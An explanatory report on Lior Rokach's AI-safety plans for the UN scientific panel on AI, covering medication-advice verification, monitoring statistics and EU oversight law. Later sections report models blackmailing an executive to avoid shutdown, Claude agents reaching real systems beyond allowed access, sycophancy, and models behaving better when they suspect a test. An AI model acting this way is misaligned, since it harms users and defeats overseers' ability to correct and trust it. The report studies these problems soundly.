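# Lior Rokach's AI-safety priorities on the United Nations scientific panel on AI

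## Who Lior Rokach is, and what he told JNS in March 2026

Lior Rokach is a computer scientist and professor of AI at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. He is the only Israeli among the 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to give governments scientific assessments of AI, including its benefits and dangers, and appointed the members in February 2026 for three-year terms.

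Just before the panel's first meeting, Rokach described his plans in an interview with JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs, published as *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*. He said he would stress AI safety, particularly "how to ensure that AI operates according to its design". He also wanted to work on "a control system that will prevent unintended harm" to people. "Control system" probably includes the checks and monitoring around an AI system and the power to step in when something goes wrong. But JNS reports no technical definition from Rokach and doesn't say who would build or run such a system.

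Rokach gave the example of a user who uploads an electronic health record and asks for advice on medication. The AI system should recommend the right drug. The article classes this among the apparently simple tasks and countering hackers among the harder ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have guardrails, which are measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, but Rokach said that users can get round them very easily. He worried about such a tool "in the hands of the wrong people", and named terrorism and cybercrime as possible uses.

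Rokach also told JNS that Israel has "exceptional human capital" in AI but is small when it comes to competing for compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run AI. Only large countries such as the United States and China have it on a massive scale. This remark concerns national capacity more than safety, and the article links it to his view that Israel must have a place on the panel. The article doesn't explain how a place would help. The panel does not distribute chips, so a member could at most raise the problem of small countries with governments.

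Rokach said the panel would produce a scholarly assessment of AI. It would also watch the field as it develops and "raise red flags in a timely manner".

### AI safety and AI security

Not all of Rokach's examples in the interview illustrate the priority he announced. The reason is clear from his April 2026 op-ed in The Jerusalem Post, where he distinguishes two kinds of risk. AI safety, as he uses the term, concerns design and the prevention of unintended harm, and his example is again a system that accidentally recommends the wrong medication. AI security concerns hostile people who deliberately exploit AI, and his examples range from impersonation and fraud to advanced cyberattacks and untraceable biological weapons.

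The priority he announced is a safety priority by these definitions, since it concerns "unintended harm". But the medication case is the only example in the interview that belongs to safety. Hacking, the evasion of guardrails, terrorism and cybercrime all involve someone who intends harm, so they belong to security. JNS describes both the medication case and the hacking case as part of keeping AI safe, but that sentence is a paraphrase, so it may have been the reporter, not Rokach, who grouped them. JNS later writes that he focuses on "safety and security", but doesn't explain the difference.

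This difference affects how engineers test a system. To find out whether it gives sound medication advice, they can collect representative cases, decide what the correct answers are, and count the errors, since nobody is trying to make the system fail. Guardrails have to hold against people who look for the one request that gets through and change their approach when it stops working, so a low error rate on ordinary requests is little reassurance. Good results on either kind of test are therefore weak evidence about the other.

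The op-ed calls safety and security "overlapping", and a hypothetical case shows why. A model might recommend the wrong drug because its training data were poor, which is a safety failure, or because an intruder altered the patient's record, which is a security failure. The patient suffers the same harm either way, and the same human check might have caught both errors.

Some of the risks in the op-ed fit neither description neatly. Rokach writes that models can change their behaviour when they detect that they are being evaluated. He also cites stress tests by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which models blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. No hostile person directs the model in these cases, so they are safety risks under his distinction. But a model that behaves differently during evaluation causes some of the same difficulties as an attacker, because good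 test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

The op-ed also covers employment, education and Israel's economy. It repeats the point about compute and adds a conclusion that is not in the interview, that Israel should invest heavily in AI education and training because it cannot match the superpowers in computing resources.

### His research and business record

Rokach earned his degrees at Tel Aviv University, finishing a doctorate in 2004, and joined Ben-Gurion University in 2005. According to his university page, he founded Ben-Gurion's machine learning laboratory in 2006. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of his technical work is on ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models in the hope that their separate errors will partly cancel out. He has also written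 a textbook on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about its features, and co-edited a handbook on recommender systems, which suggest products to online shoppers. According to AbeBooks' author biography, *Lior Rokach*, he has written more than 400 papers and book chapters.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives his fields as machine learning for cybersecurity, healthcare and bioinformatics. His first two examples for JNS also came from healthcare and cybersecurity. His record is stronger in security than in safety, as he defines them. The Ben-Gurion University page describes algorithms that identify malicious software and protect users' data. The patents it lists include methods for confirming a computer user's identity from typing rhythm and for detecting the misuse of data inside an organisation's network.

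Two items come closer to addressing whether a system works as its designers intended. One is a 2017 United States patent on detecting and diagnosing sensor faults in autonomous systems. The other is a 2022 paper on Deepchecks, a software library for testing and validating machine learning models and their data. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Rokach last among the paper's ten authors. Both items date from before chatbots of the kind he discussed with JNS came into wide use. In 2025, he and his colleague Michael Fire led a study that found the safeguards of leading chatbots easy to bypass.

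JNS also says he formerly chaired his university's department of software and information systems, co-founded four AI companies and holds more than 20 patents. An earlier JNS article by Wagenheim, *Israeli computer scientist tapped for UN panel on artificial intelligence*, gives the same figures. Neither article names the companies.

The omission matters more here than it would for most professors because the panel has rules on outside interests. The resolution that set up the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose every conflict of interest, including financial ones, when they are nominated and for as long as they serve. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that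 the panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this is not evidence of capture by industry, and their complaint applies to all 40 members. A reader of the report therefore cannot tell whether any of Rokach's companies sells something that the panel's findings would affect.

### How he came to the panel

The panel originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly established the panel and set its terms in Resolution 79/325, passed on 26 August 2025. An open call for candidates followed. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists AI safety among the core fields of expertise sought, along with machine learning and robotics.

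About 2,600 people from 140 countries applied. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). The General Assembly approved the whole list later that month by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

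Rokach told JNS that he heard of the call for applications from Israel's Foreign Ministry, which "stressed why it is important to apply" despite recent friction between Israel and the UN. The ministry's involvement was consistent with the resolution, which instructs the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states but also provides that members serve in their personal capacity. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that this meant independence from every government, company and institution, including the UN itself (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

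Rokach accepted the condition, telling JNS, "I'm an Israeli, but I'm not a candidate that came from the Israeli government." But the announcement from his employer, Ben-Gurion University, called him Israel's "sole representative", which he is not under the resolution. His insistence that Israel needs a place on the panel is also slightly at odds with the rule. The two are compatible if he means that the panel benefits from someone who knows the difficulties of a small country with strong researchers and little compute, but they are harder to reconcile if he means that Israel benefits from having someone on the panel. The interview does not make clear which he meant.

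### What the resolution allows

The UN General Assembly asked the panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it has no mandate to run its own experiments. If Rokach wants the panel to report how often chatbots give wrong advice on medication, other researchers must already have measured it. The panel's main product is an annual summary report. It may also publish thematic briefs, which are shorter and cover one issue, when it thinks them necessary.

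The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On a natural reading, the panel may tell governments how often a given safeguard fails, but may not tell them to make a better one compulsory. This restricts Rokach more than it would a scientist who keeps out of policy, because he has publicly called for regulation. In Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution*, an article on the 2025 chatbot study, he compared AI models stripped of their safeguards to unlicensed weapons and said they "must be regulated with the same urgency". He added that effective safeguards are much harder to build for AI agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. A later article from the university, *Clear and Present Danger*, reports his view that some companies now look for weaknesses in their own systems but still do far too little. The resolution does not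 stop him from repeating these views in his own name, but the panel's reports cannot present them as recommendations.

The resolution confines the panel to "the non-military domain", so military AI is outside its mandate. The panel therefore cannot address how to keep autonomous weapons under control, even though that would fit Rokach's stated priority very well. Terrorism and cybercrime, which he did mention, are harder to classify because the resolution doesn't specify further what counts as military. Still, excluding crimes by private individuals would be a strained reading.

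Rokach's description of the panel as a body that raises red flags goes further than the resolution, which mentions neither red flags nor continuous monitoring. Its closest provisions are for thematic briefs and for updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year. Ben-Gurion University similarly wrote of a global "early warning system". Rokach also called the panel permanent in The Jerusalem Post, but the General Assembly has left that open. It may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

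No one had assigned Rokach to safety when he spoke to JNS; he was describing what he intended to work on. JNS writes that he focuses on safety and security while colleagues take up the labour market, education and other subjects. But he spoke to the agency before the panel's first meeting, where Guterres told members that they still had to set priorities and form working groups. Several colleagues could also claim safety as their subject. The United Nations list includes Qinghua Lu, who contributes to AI safety work in Australia, and Maximilian Nickel, who leads research at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims that people intend. It also includes Bilal Mateen, a digital health specialist who trained as a physician.

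### The timetable, and the record since March

Rokach told JNS that the panel would first meet that week, by Zoom. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* dates the meeting to 3 March 2026, so the interview took place at the very start of March.

The article wrongly gives June as the date of the panel's first in-person meeting. The members met in Madrid on 22 April, in the lower house of the Spanish parliament, as the Spanish prime minister's office reported in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). Okic's *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, written for the UN's news service, confirms that the first in-person meeting was in Madrid. June may have been the plan when Rokach spoke. The article's other forecast, a first report by July, was correct. The United Nations (2026)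 released a preliminary report on 1 July and announced a comprehensive one for 2027.

Rokach has said little publicly about what he wants from the panel. His university held back interviews until the General Assembly had voted, according to The Media Line's *Israeli AI Researcher Selected for New UN Panel*. After the vote, he spoke to JNS for a short article with fewer than a dozen quoted sentences, and the op-ed followed. Web searches in Hebrew and English turn up no later interview or talk in which he discusses the panel, no public comment from him on the preliminary report, and no account from him of which parts of it, if any, he worked on. The most recent dated item, Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The AI Tsunami is Here* (2026), is a summary of the op-ed from 8 May 2026 and contains no new statement from him.

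## Medication advice from a health record as a test of AI working as designed

JNS gives the medication example in one sentence, so this section illustrates it with an invented patient. A 74-year-old woman with poor kidney function takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She uploads her health record to a chatbot, says she has a urinary infection, and asks which antibiotic to take.

To answer well, the system has to find the relevant facts in the record, recall accurate information about the possible drugs, check those drugs and their doses against her other medicines and her kidney function, and word the advice so that she can act on it. A language model may not perform these tasks separately, but a tester has reason to assess them separately because an error in any of them can lead to a wrong recommendation, and each kind of error needs a different remedy.

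### Where the advice can go wrong

Health records build up over years, and clinicians write them for other clinicians. Her record might list a drug her doctor stopped long ago, or contain the kidney result only in a scanned letter that software reads badly. It probably omits whatever she bought without a prescription. If the system misses the warfarin, its advice can be dangerous even if every later step is sound.

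The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains why language models have difficulty recalling drug facts. A model learns from its training text how to turn one sentence into many others, for example by changing the subject or the level of detail. These changes usually keep the sentence fluent but much less often keep it true. If a model swaps one antibiotic's name for another in a sentence about dosage, the result still reads like a textbook, and the patient has no way to spot the error.

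A drug that is a reasonable answer to a general question about urinary infections may be wrong for this patient. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common treatment, strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. Nitrofurantoin, another common choice, interacts less with warfarin, but doctors generally avoid it when the kidneys work poorly. A developer can connect the model to a database of drug interactions, but this helps only if the model passes on the complete list of her medicines.

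Finally, the system can have the right facts and still give the wrong advice. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led a test of ChatGPT Health, described such a case in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. The chatbot's explanation mentioned early warning signs of respiratory failure in a patient with asthma, but it advised waiting instead of seeking emergency treatment.

Small error rates add up over these four steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all four are right about 96% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), so about 4 recommendations in 100 would be wrong.

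### What "according to its design" can mean

For conventional software, Rokach's phrase has a fairly clear meaning. The designers of a dose calculator write a formula, and a tester checks the program's output against it. Nobody writes a comparable specification for a chatbot. Its developer chooses the training text, trains the model to predict the next piece of that text, trains it further on examples or ratings of good answers, and perhaps publishes rules for its behaviour. None of these steps specifies the right antibiotic for every possible record.

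"Design" could mean what the developer trained the system to do or what the developer wanted from it. In the first sense, a fluent falsehood may count as working by design, since training on prediction rewards plausible text. Rokach presumably means the second, because he treats the wrong medication as a failure. The panel likewise defines verification as assessing whether AI systems function as intended, and it calls this an open challenge. To test an intention such as "recommend the right drug", someone first has to turn it into cases with agreed answers, and doctors will disagree about some of them.

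A system can also fulfil a bad intention. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, can be an example. Suppose the patient writes that a neighbour's leftover antibiotics should be fine, and the chatbot agrees. The system has failed if the developer wanted accurate advice. But if the developer wanted people to enjoy the conversation and come back, and rewarded the model for pleasing them, the system is working as designed and would pass a test against the developer's own aims.

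The panel's account of sycophancy supports both readings. The panel calls sycophancy an alignment failure, but also attributes it to people's preference for answers that agree with them and mentions systems rewarded for validation instead of accuracy. Rokach has noted the tendency too, describing models in The Jerusalem Post as "inherently trained to please their human operators". He was explaining why attackers can manipulate them, but the same training could harm a patient with no hostile intent. His stated aim is AI that operates according to its design, which protects the patient only if the design puts her health first.

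It therefore matters who is responsible for the design. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI hides those people. He compares it with earlier definitions, such as the 2019 one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which refers to "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", infer outputs from inputs, and learn from experience. Its definition mentions neither objectives nor designers, and Salvaggio expects policies based on the report to omit them too.

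Salvaggio's criticism of the definition is fair, and it matters for verification because nobody can check whether a system works as intended without asking who intended what. But Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the panel did not start the trend. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored only "designed to".

Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that most of the report undermines its one sensible remark about design decisions. The panel writes that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods, and that private firms make many of the decisions on training data, safeguards and release. It also calls persuasion by AI "engineered, not inevitable" and says that educating users is no substitute for developer responsibility. Salvaggio is only partly right to suggest that the panel takes its examples of harm from language models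 and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI, since it reports that a carefully designed AI tutor helped students in Türkiye with mathematics practice. He has a better case against some individual sentences, such as the one saying that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong interactions, which obscures the role of the companies that trained them.

### Tests of chatbots that give medical advice

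ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, closely resembles the product in Rokach's example. It invites users to upload their medical records, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York conducted its first independent safety evaluation (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*). They tested triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, but not the choice of medication.

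Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short patient descriptions written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. They presented each description under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. The chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency, but it underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overrated that of 65% of non-urgent cases.

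It correctly identified textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but underrated others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the study's peer review file, one reviewer thought that the tendency towards middling answers probably reflected the distribution of the training data. If so, the failure would come from the system's design rather than from an attacker or an ordinary software fault.

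When the description of a case played down the symptoms, the odds that the recommendation would shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high (epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026)). This resembles sycophancy, though the researchers classed it as anchoring, the undue influence of one early piece of information. They found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender, but with only 60 underlying cases they could easily have missed a modest one.

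The researchers built a stress test, and real users may bring a milder mix of complaints, so these figures are not error rates for the public. The researchers also tested the product within weeks of its launch, and later versions may do better or worse. The written descriptions reveal little about how well the system finds one important fact in a long, untidy record.

Real users can also do worse than such a test implies. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, discusses the ChatGPT Health study together with a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used other sources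 of their choice. Part of the reason was that users left out details or did not act on what they read. Ranji argues that real-world triage is the decisive test and that human clinicians are still better at it.

The panel similarly holds in the United Nations report that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. It notes that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. That category is broad, so the share that concerns medication must be smaller, but people clearly do use general-purpose chatbots this way.

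For clinical work, the panel prefers task-specific AI, which developers build for one job such as reading eye scans, because it is easier to govern in high-stakes fields and fits existing medical regulation. The panel considers general-purpose AI better suited to paperwork and says it needs guardrails against unintended clinical use. Recommending a drug from an uploaded health record is such a use unless the chatbot's developer has adapted and tested it for that purpose. Rokach assumes in his example that the system should give the recommendation, but the panel's findings leave open whether a general chatbot should give one.

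Specialised tools make mistakes too. The panel cites a national health app whose healthcare assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy in first-line triage, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The assistant was still wrong in 7 cases out of 100. The panel adds that such tools work best within professional care, where someone can follow up.

### Uneven performance across languages and cultures

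A correct recommendation can still become dangerous in translation. The panel gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides, and changed smallpox to syphilis. The panel doesn't say how often such errors happen, but the examples show that checking a medication tool only in English doesn't establish what a Tigrinya speaker will read.

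Rokach made a related point about culture in his op-ed, writing that AI systems are 79% accurate on questions about US culture but only 12% accurate on questions about Ethiopian culture. He cited no source, but the same figures appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out two months earlier and is probably where he found them.

The numbers come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 language models on everyday matters such as food, sport and family life. On short-answer questions, the models averaged 79.22% for the United States and 12.18% for Ethiopia. But the researchers asked the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the gap reflects both weak knowledge of Ethiopian life and weak command of Amharic. Neither the safety report's summary nor Rokach's mentions this. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

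An update makes it possible to separate the two causes, at least roughly. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the same material. They also used a multiple-choice version in which the model picks one of four answers.

| Test | Ethiopian questions in | US score | Ethiopian score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, average of 16 models (Myung and colleagues) | Amharic | 79.2% | 12.2% | 67 |
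| Short answers, GPT-4.1 (Ousidhoum and colleagues) | Amharic | 80.2% | 35.4% | 45 |
| Short answers, GPT-4.1 (Ousidhoum and colleagues) | English | 80.2% | 42.2% | 38 |
| Multiple choice, GPT-4.1 (Ousidhoum and colleagues) | English | 95.2% | 77.2% | 18 |

Asking GPT-4.1 in English closes only about 7 points of the 45-point gap. Rokach was right that the disparity is large, but his figures overstate it for this newer model, and its size depends heavily on the form of the question. Automatic marking also adds uncertainty. When human judges re-marked one team's answers in Persian, the score rose by 18 points.

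Some entries in the 2026 competition did far better. Two teams scored about 97% or more on the original Ethiopian questions, but both averaged below 60% on new sets for other places. These sets used translated or adapted versions of the original questions, with newly collected local answers. The original questions and answers had been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some of the underlying models had already been trained on them. A published set of medication cases could lose its value for verification in the same way, which is a reason to keep test cases private.

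None of these questions was medical. A model that answers incorrectly about what Ethiopian children eat as a snack may still identify an antibiotic's interaction with warfarin. The cultural scores cannot replace tests of medical advice, but they are a reason to run those tests separately for each language and population.

### What 3,000 test cases without an error would prove

Suppose a developer wants to show that its medication tool errs less than once in 1,000 recommendations. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row would be 0.999 to the power n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. A tester who finds no errors in about 3,000 cases can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the error rate to be ruled out gives the approximate number of cases needed, a shortcut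 statisticians call the rule of three.

If one of the 3,000 cases produced an error, the tester would need about 4,700 cases with only that one error to support the same conclusion. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without any errors. A perfect score on 60 cases would rule out only error rates above about 5%. Presenting each of the 60 in 16 versions gives 960 responses but not 960 independent patients, so it doesn't make up for the small number of cases.

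Even a proven error rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be acceptable, because a service that answered a million medication questions could give a thousand wrong recommendations. A slightly late dose and a fatal interaction also each count as one error, so a tester has to set stricter limits for errors that could kill.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the tool will handle in use. Suppose all 3,000 come from complete, well-organised records in English, and the tool makes no mistakes on them. But in use, one patient in ten has a record with important gaps, and the tool is wrong for 2% of those patients. The overall error rate is then at least 0.1 × 0.02, or 2 in 1,000, which is twice the limit the developer claims to have met. Testing another 30,000 records of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

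A better sample would include incomplete records, several languages, and patients who describe their symptoms vaguely or play them down. People would also need to conduct the conversations, because models in the randomised trial were much less accurate when ordinary users were involved. But patients and their questions change, and so does the software whenever the developer updates it. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. The developer therefore has to keep checking the tool's advice after release, and a person needs the power to step in when that advice is wrong.

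## Control systems meant to stop unintended harm

When Rokach spoke to JNS about a "control system", he included checking a medication tool's advice after release and stepping in when the advice is wrong. He has not said what else would belong to it. Engineers and regulators who write about controlling AI usually mean some combination of limits on what the system may access, monitoring, rules for when it must defer to a person, a way to stop or reverse its actions, and incident reporting. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, uses "oversight" to mean auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

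These measures matter more for an AI agent than for a chatbot, because an agent acts. If the 74-year-old patient on warfarin lets an agent order her antibiotic from the pharmacy, the wrong drug may be on its way before she has a chance to question the choice or ask her doctor about it, as she might have done with a chatbot's recommendation.

### What each measure does and where it fails

Access limits would let the agent read her record and prepare an order, but not change the record or open anyone else's. They hold even when the model's judgement is poor, but they depend on people setting them up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration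 had connected it to the open internet. Limits also make the agent less useful. Barring it from placing orders prevents it from placing a wrong one, but the patient then has to place them herself.

Monitoring means watching what the agent does and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), it can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, and can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. The monitor is now often another language model, which reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. It can check far more activity than people could read, but it may share the agent's blind spots. If both models learned the same wrong dose from similar training text, the monitor will approve the error. UK AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

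A rule for deferring might require an AI agent to ask a pharmacist whenever the patient takes warfarin. But the agent won't ask if it overlooks the drug, for example in a scanned letter. Adding more rules helps up to a point, after which the pharmacist receives so many requests that she starts approving them unread. The panel's preliminary report says that systems need explicit criteria for when an agent must defer, but it also warns that having a human review every step does not automatically improve outcomes. It would instead assign people mainly to work that involves high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that no automatic check can yet verify.

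Whether someone can stop or reverse an agent's action depends on how soon they intervene. The pharmacy can cancel an order before dispatch, but nobody can undo a dose the patient has already swallowed. A fast agent may also take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the first alarm. Stopping the agent can cause harm too. If someone halts it after it has cancelled an old prescription but before it has ordered the replacement, the patient is left with neither drug.

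Incident reporting can protect others after one person has been harmed, but only if someone notices the incident and passes it on. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, but the company identified it only in August because its first search missed a set of transcripts. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reporting is weakest for open-weight models because the developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

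AISI needed several of these measures itself in 2026. During its cybersecurity tests in July, agents took actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It also tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had previously given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have.

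### Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The closest legal counterpart to Rokach's control system is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Developers must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

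The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the problem of the half-finished prescription. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

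Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. But it requires only that the system be provided to its users in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this tendency. A pharmacist who knows about automation bias may still approve the 200th order of the day without reading it.

The article's only numerical standard is that two people must confirm certain identifications. It doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must be able to intervene, what share of errors oversight should catch or how many alarms one person can reasonably handle. A stop button that nobody watches would presumably fail the requirement of effective oversight, but a regulator would have to argue this without a threshold.

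The oversight duty is not yet binding. It was due to apply to the first group of high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on 27 July (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including employment and education. For AI in products already under EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

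The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The final guidance on reporting serious incidents was also missing when the Forum wrote. A medication tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall into the later group. The duty might not apply at all to a general chatbot whose developer says it is not for medical use, even if patients upload their records to it every day.

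### 95 real alarms among 10,000 false ones

Monitoring is difficult because harmful actions are rare, though it looks like the easiest measure to scale up, since software can read everything. Suppose an agent service carries out 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
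| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 106 of the 10,094 alarms is real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, checking them all takes 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The reviewer also soon learns that alarms are nearly always false. Someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time but would stop no harm.

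The proportion of false alarms depends on how often agents take harmful actions, as well as on the monitor's quality. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half the alarms would deserve attention. A claim that a monitor is "95% accurate" therefore means little to a hospital that doesn't know how often its agents take harmful actions.

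The developer could make the monitor less sensitive. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%, reviewers would face about 1,080 alarms instead of 10,094, but 20 harmful actions would get through instead of 5. That trade may be sensible when the harm is a late delivery but indefensible when it is a fatal drug interaction.

A better option is to pass every alarm to a second monitor. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a small team could read in two days. These figures depend heavily on that independence, and two monitors built on the same model would probably flag many of the same harmless actions and miss many of the same harmful ones.

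Anthropic did something similar when it looked for more cases like its four incidents. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were far too many for human reviewers. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Because the search took place after the incidents, it could not have stopped them.

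Such a search also cannot show how many cases it missed, because nobody knows the true number. UK AISI faced this problem with a monitor for detecting cheating by models. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, but they still treated its counts as minimums.

### Evaluation awareness and the blackmail test

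In his Jerusalem Post op-ed, Rokach argues that oversight is falling behind. His examples are evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and Anthropic's blackmail test.

Anthropic published the blackmail test in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave each of 16 models from several developers an ordinary business goal and access to email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the models to threaten him. The worst performers, including Claude Opus 4, blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

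That figure does not estimate how often AI blackmails people, because the researchers deliberately closed off gentler ways for the model to protect its goal and put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side in a short set of messages. Anthropic knew of no comparable case in real use, and the models tested are now well over a year old. The test does show that a model can choose blackmail without being told to, which is roughly what Rokach wrote, though he did not mention how contrived the situation was.

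Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This is evidence against the objection that the models knew they were in a story and played along. The comparison relies on what the model wrote about its situation, so it doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. But it is what one would expect if models behave better when they suspect an evaluation, and it connects Rokach's two examples.

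Recent models very often suspect that they are being evaluated. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice. That share was 43% for this model and between 32% and 36% for earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

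A simple calculation shows why the missing information matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only 40 trials can reveal the problem, and the developer has about a 45% chance (0.98 to the power 40) of seeing a perfect result. Assuming that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test is extreme, since it can consider that something might be a test without being sure. But running more trials of the same kind would be an inefficient way to find the problem, and making the trials harder to distinguish from real work would help much more.

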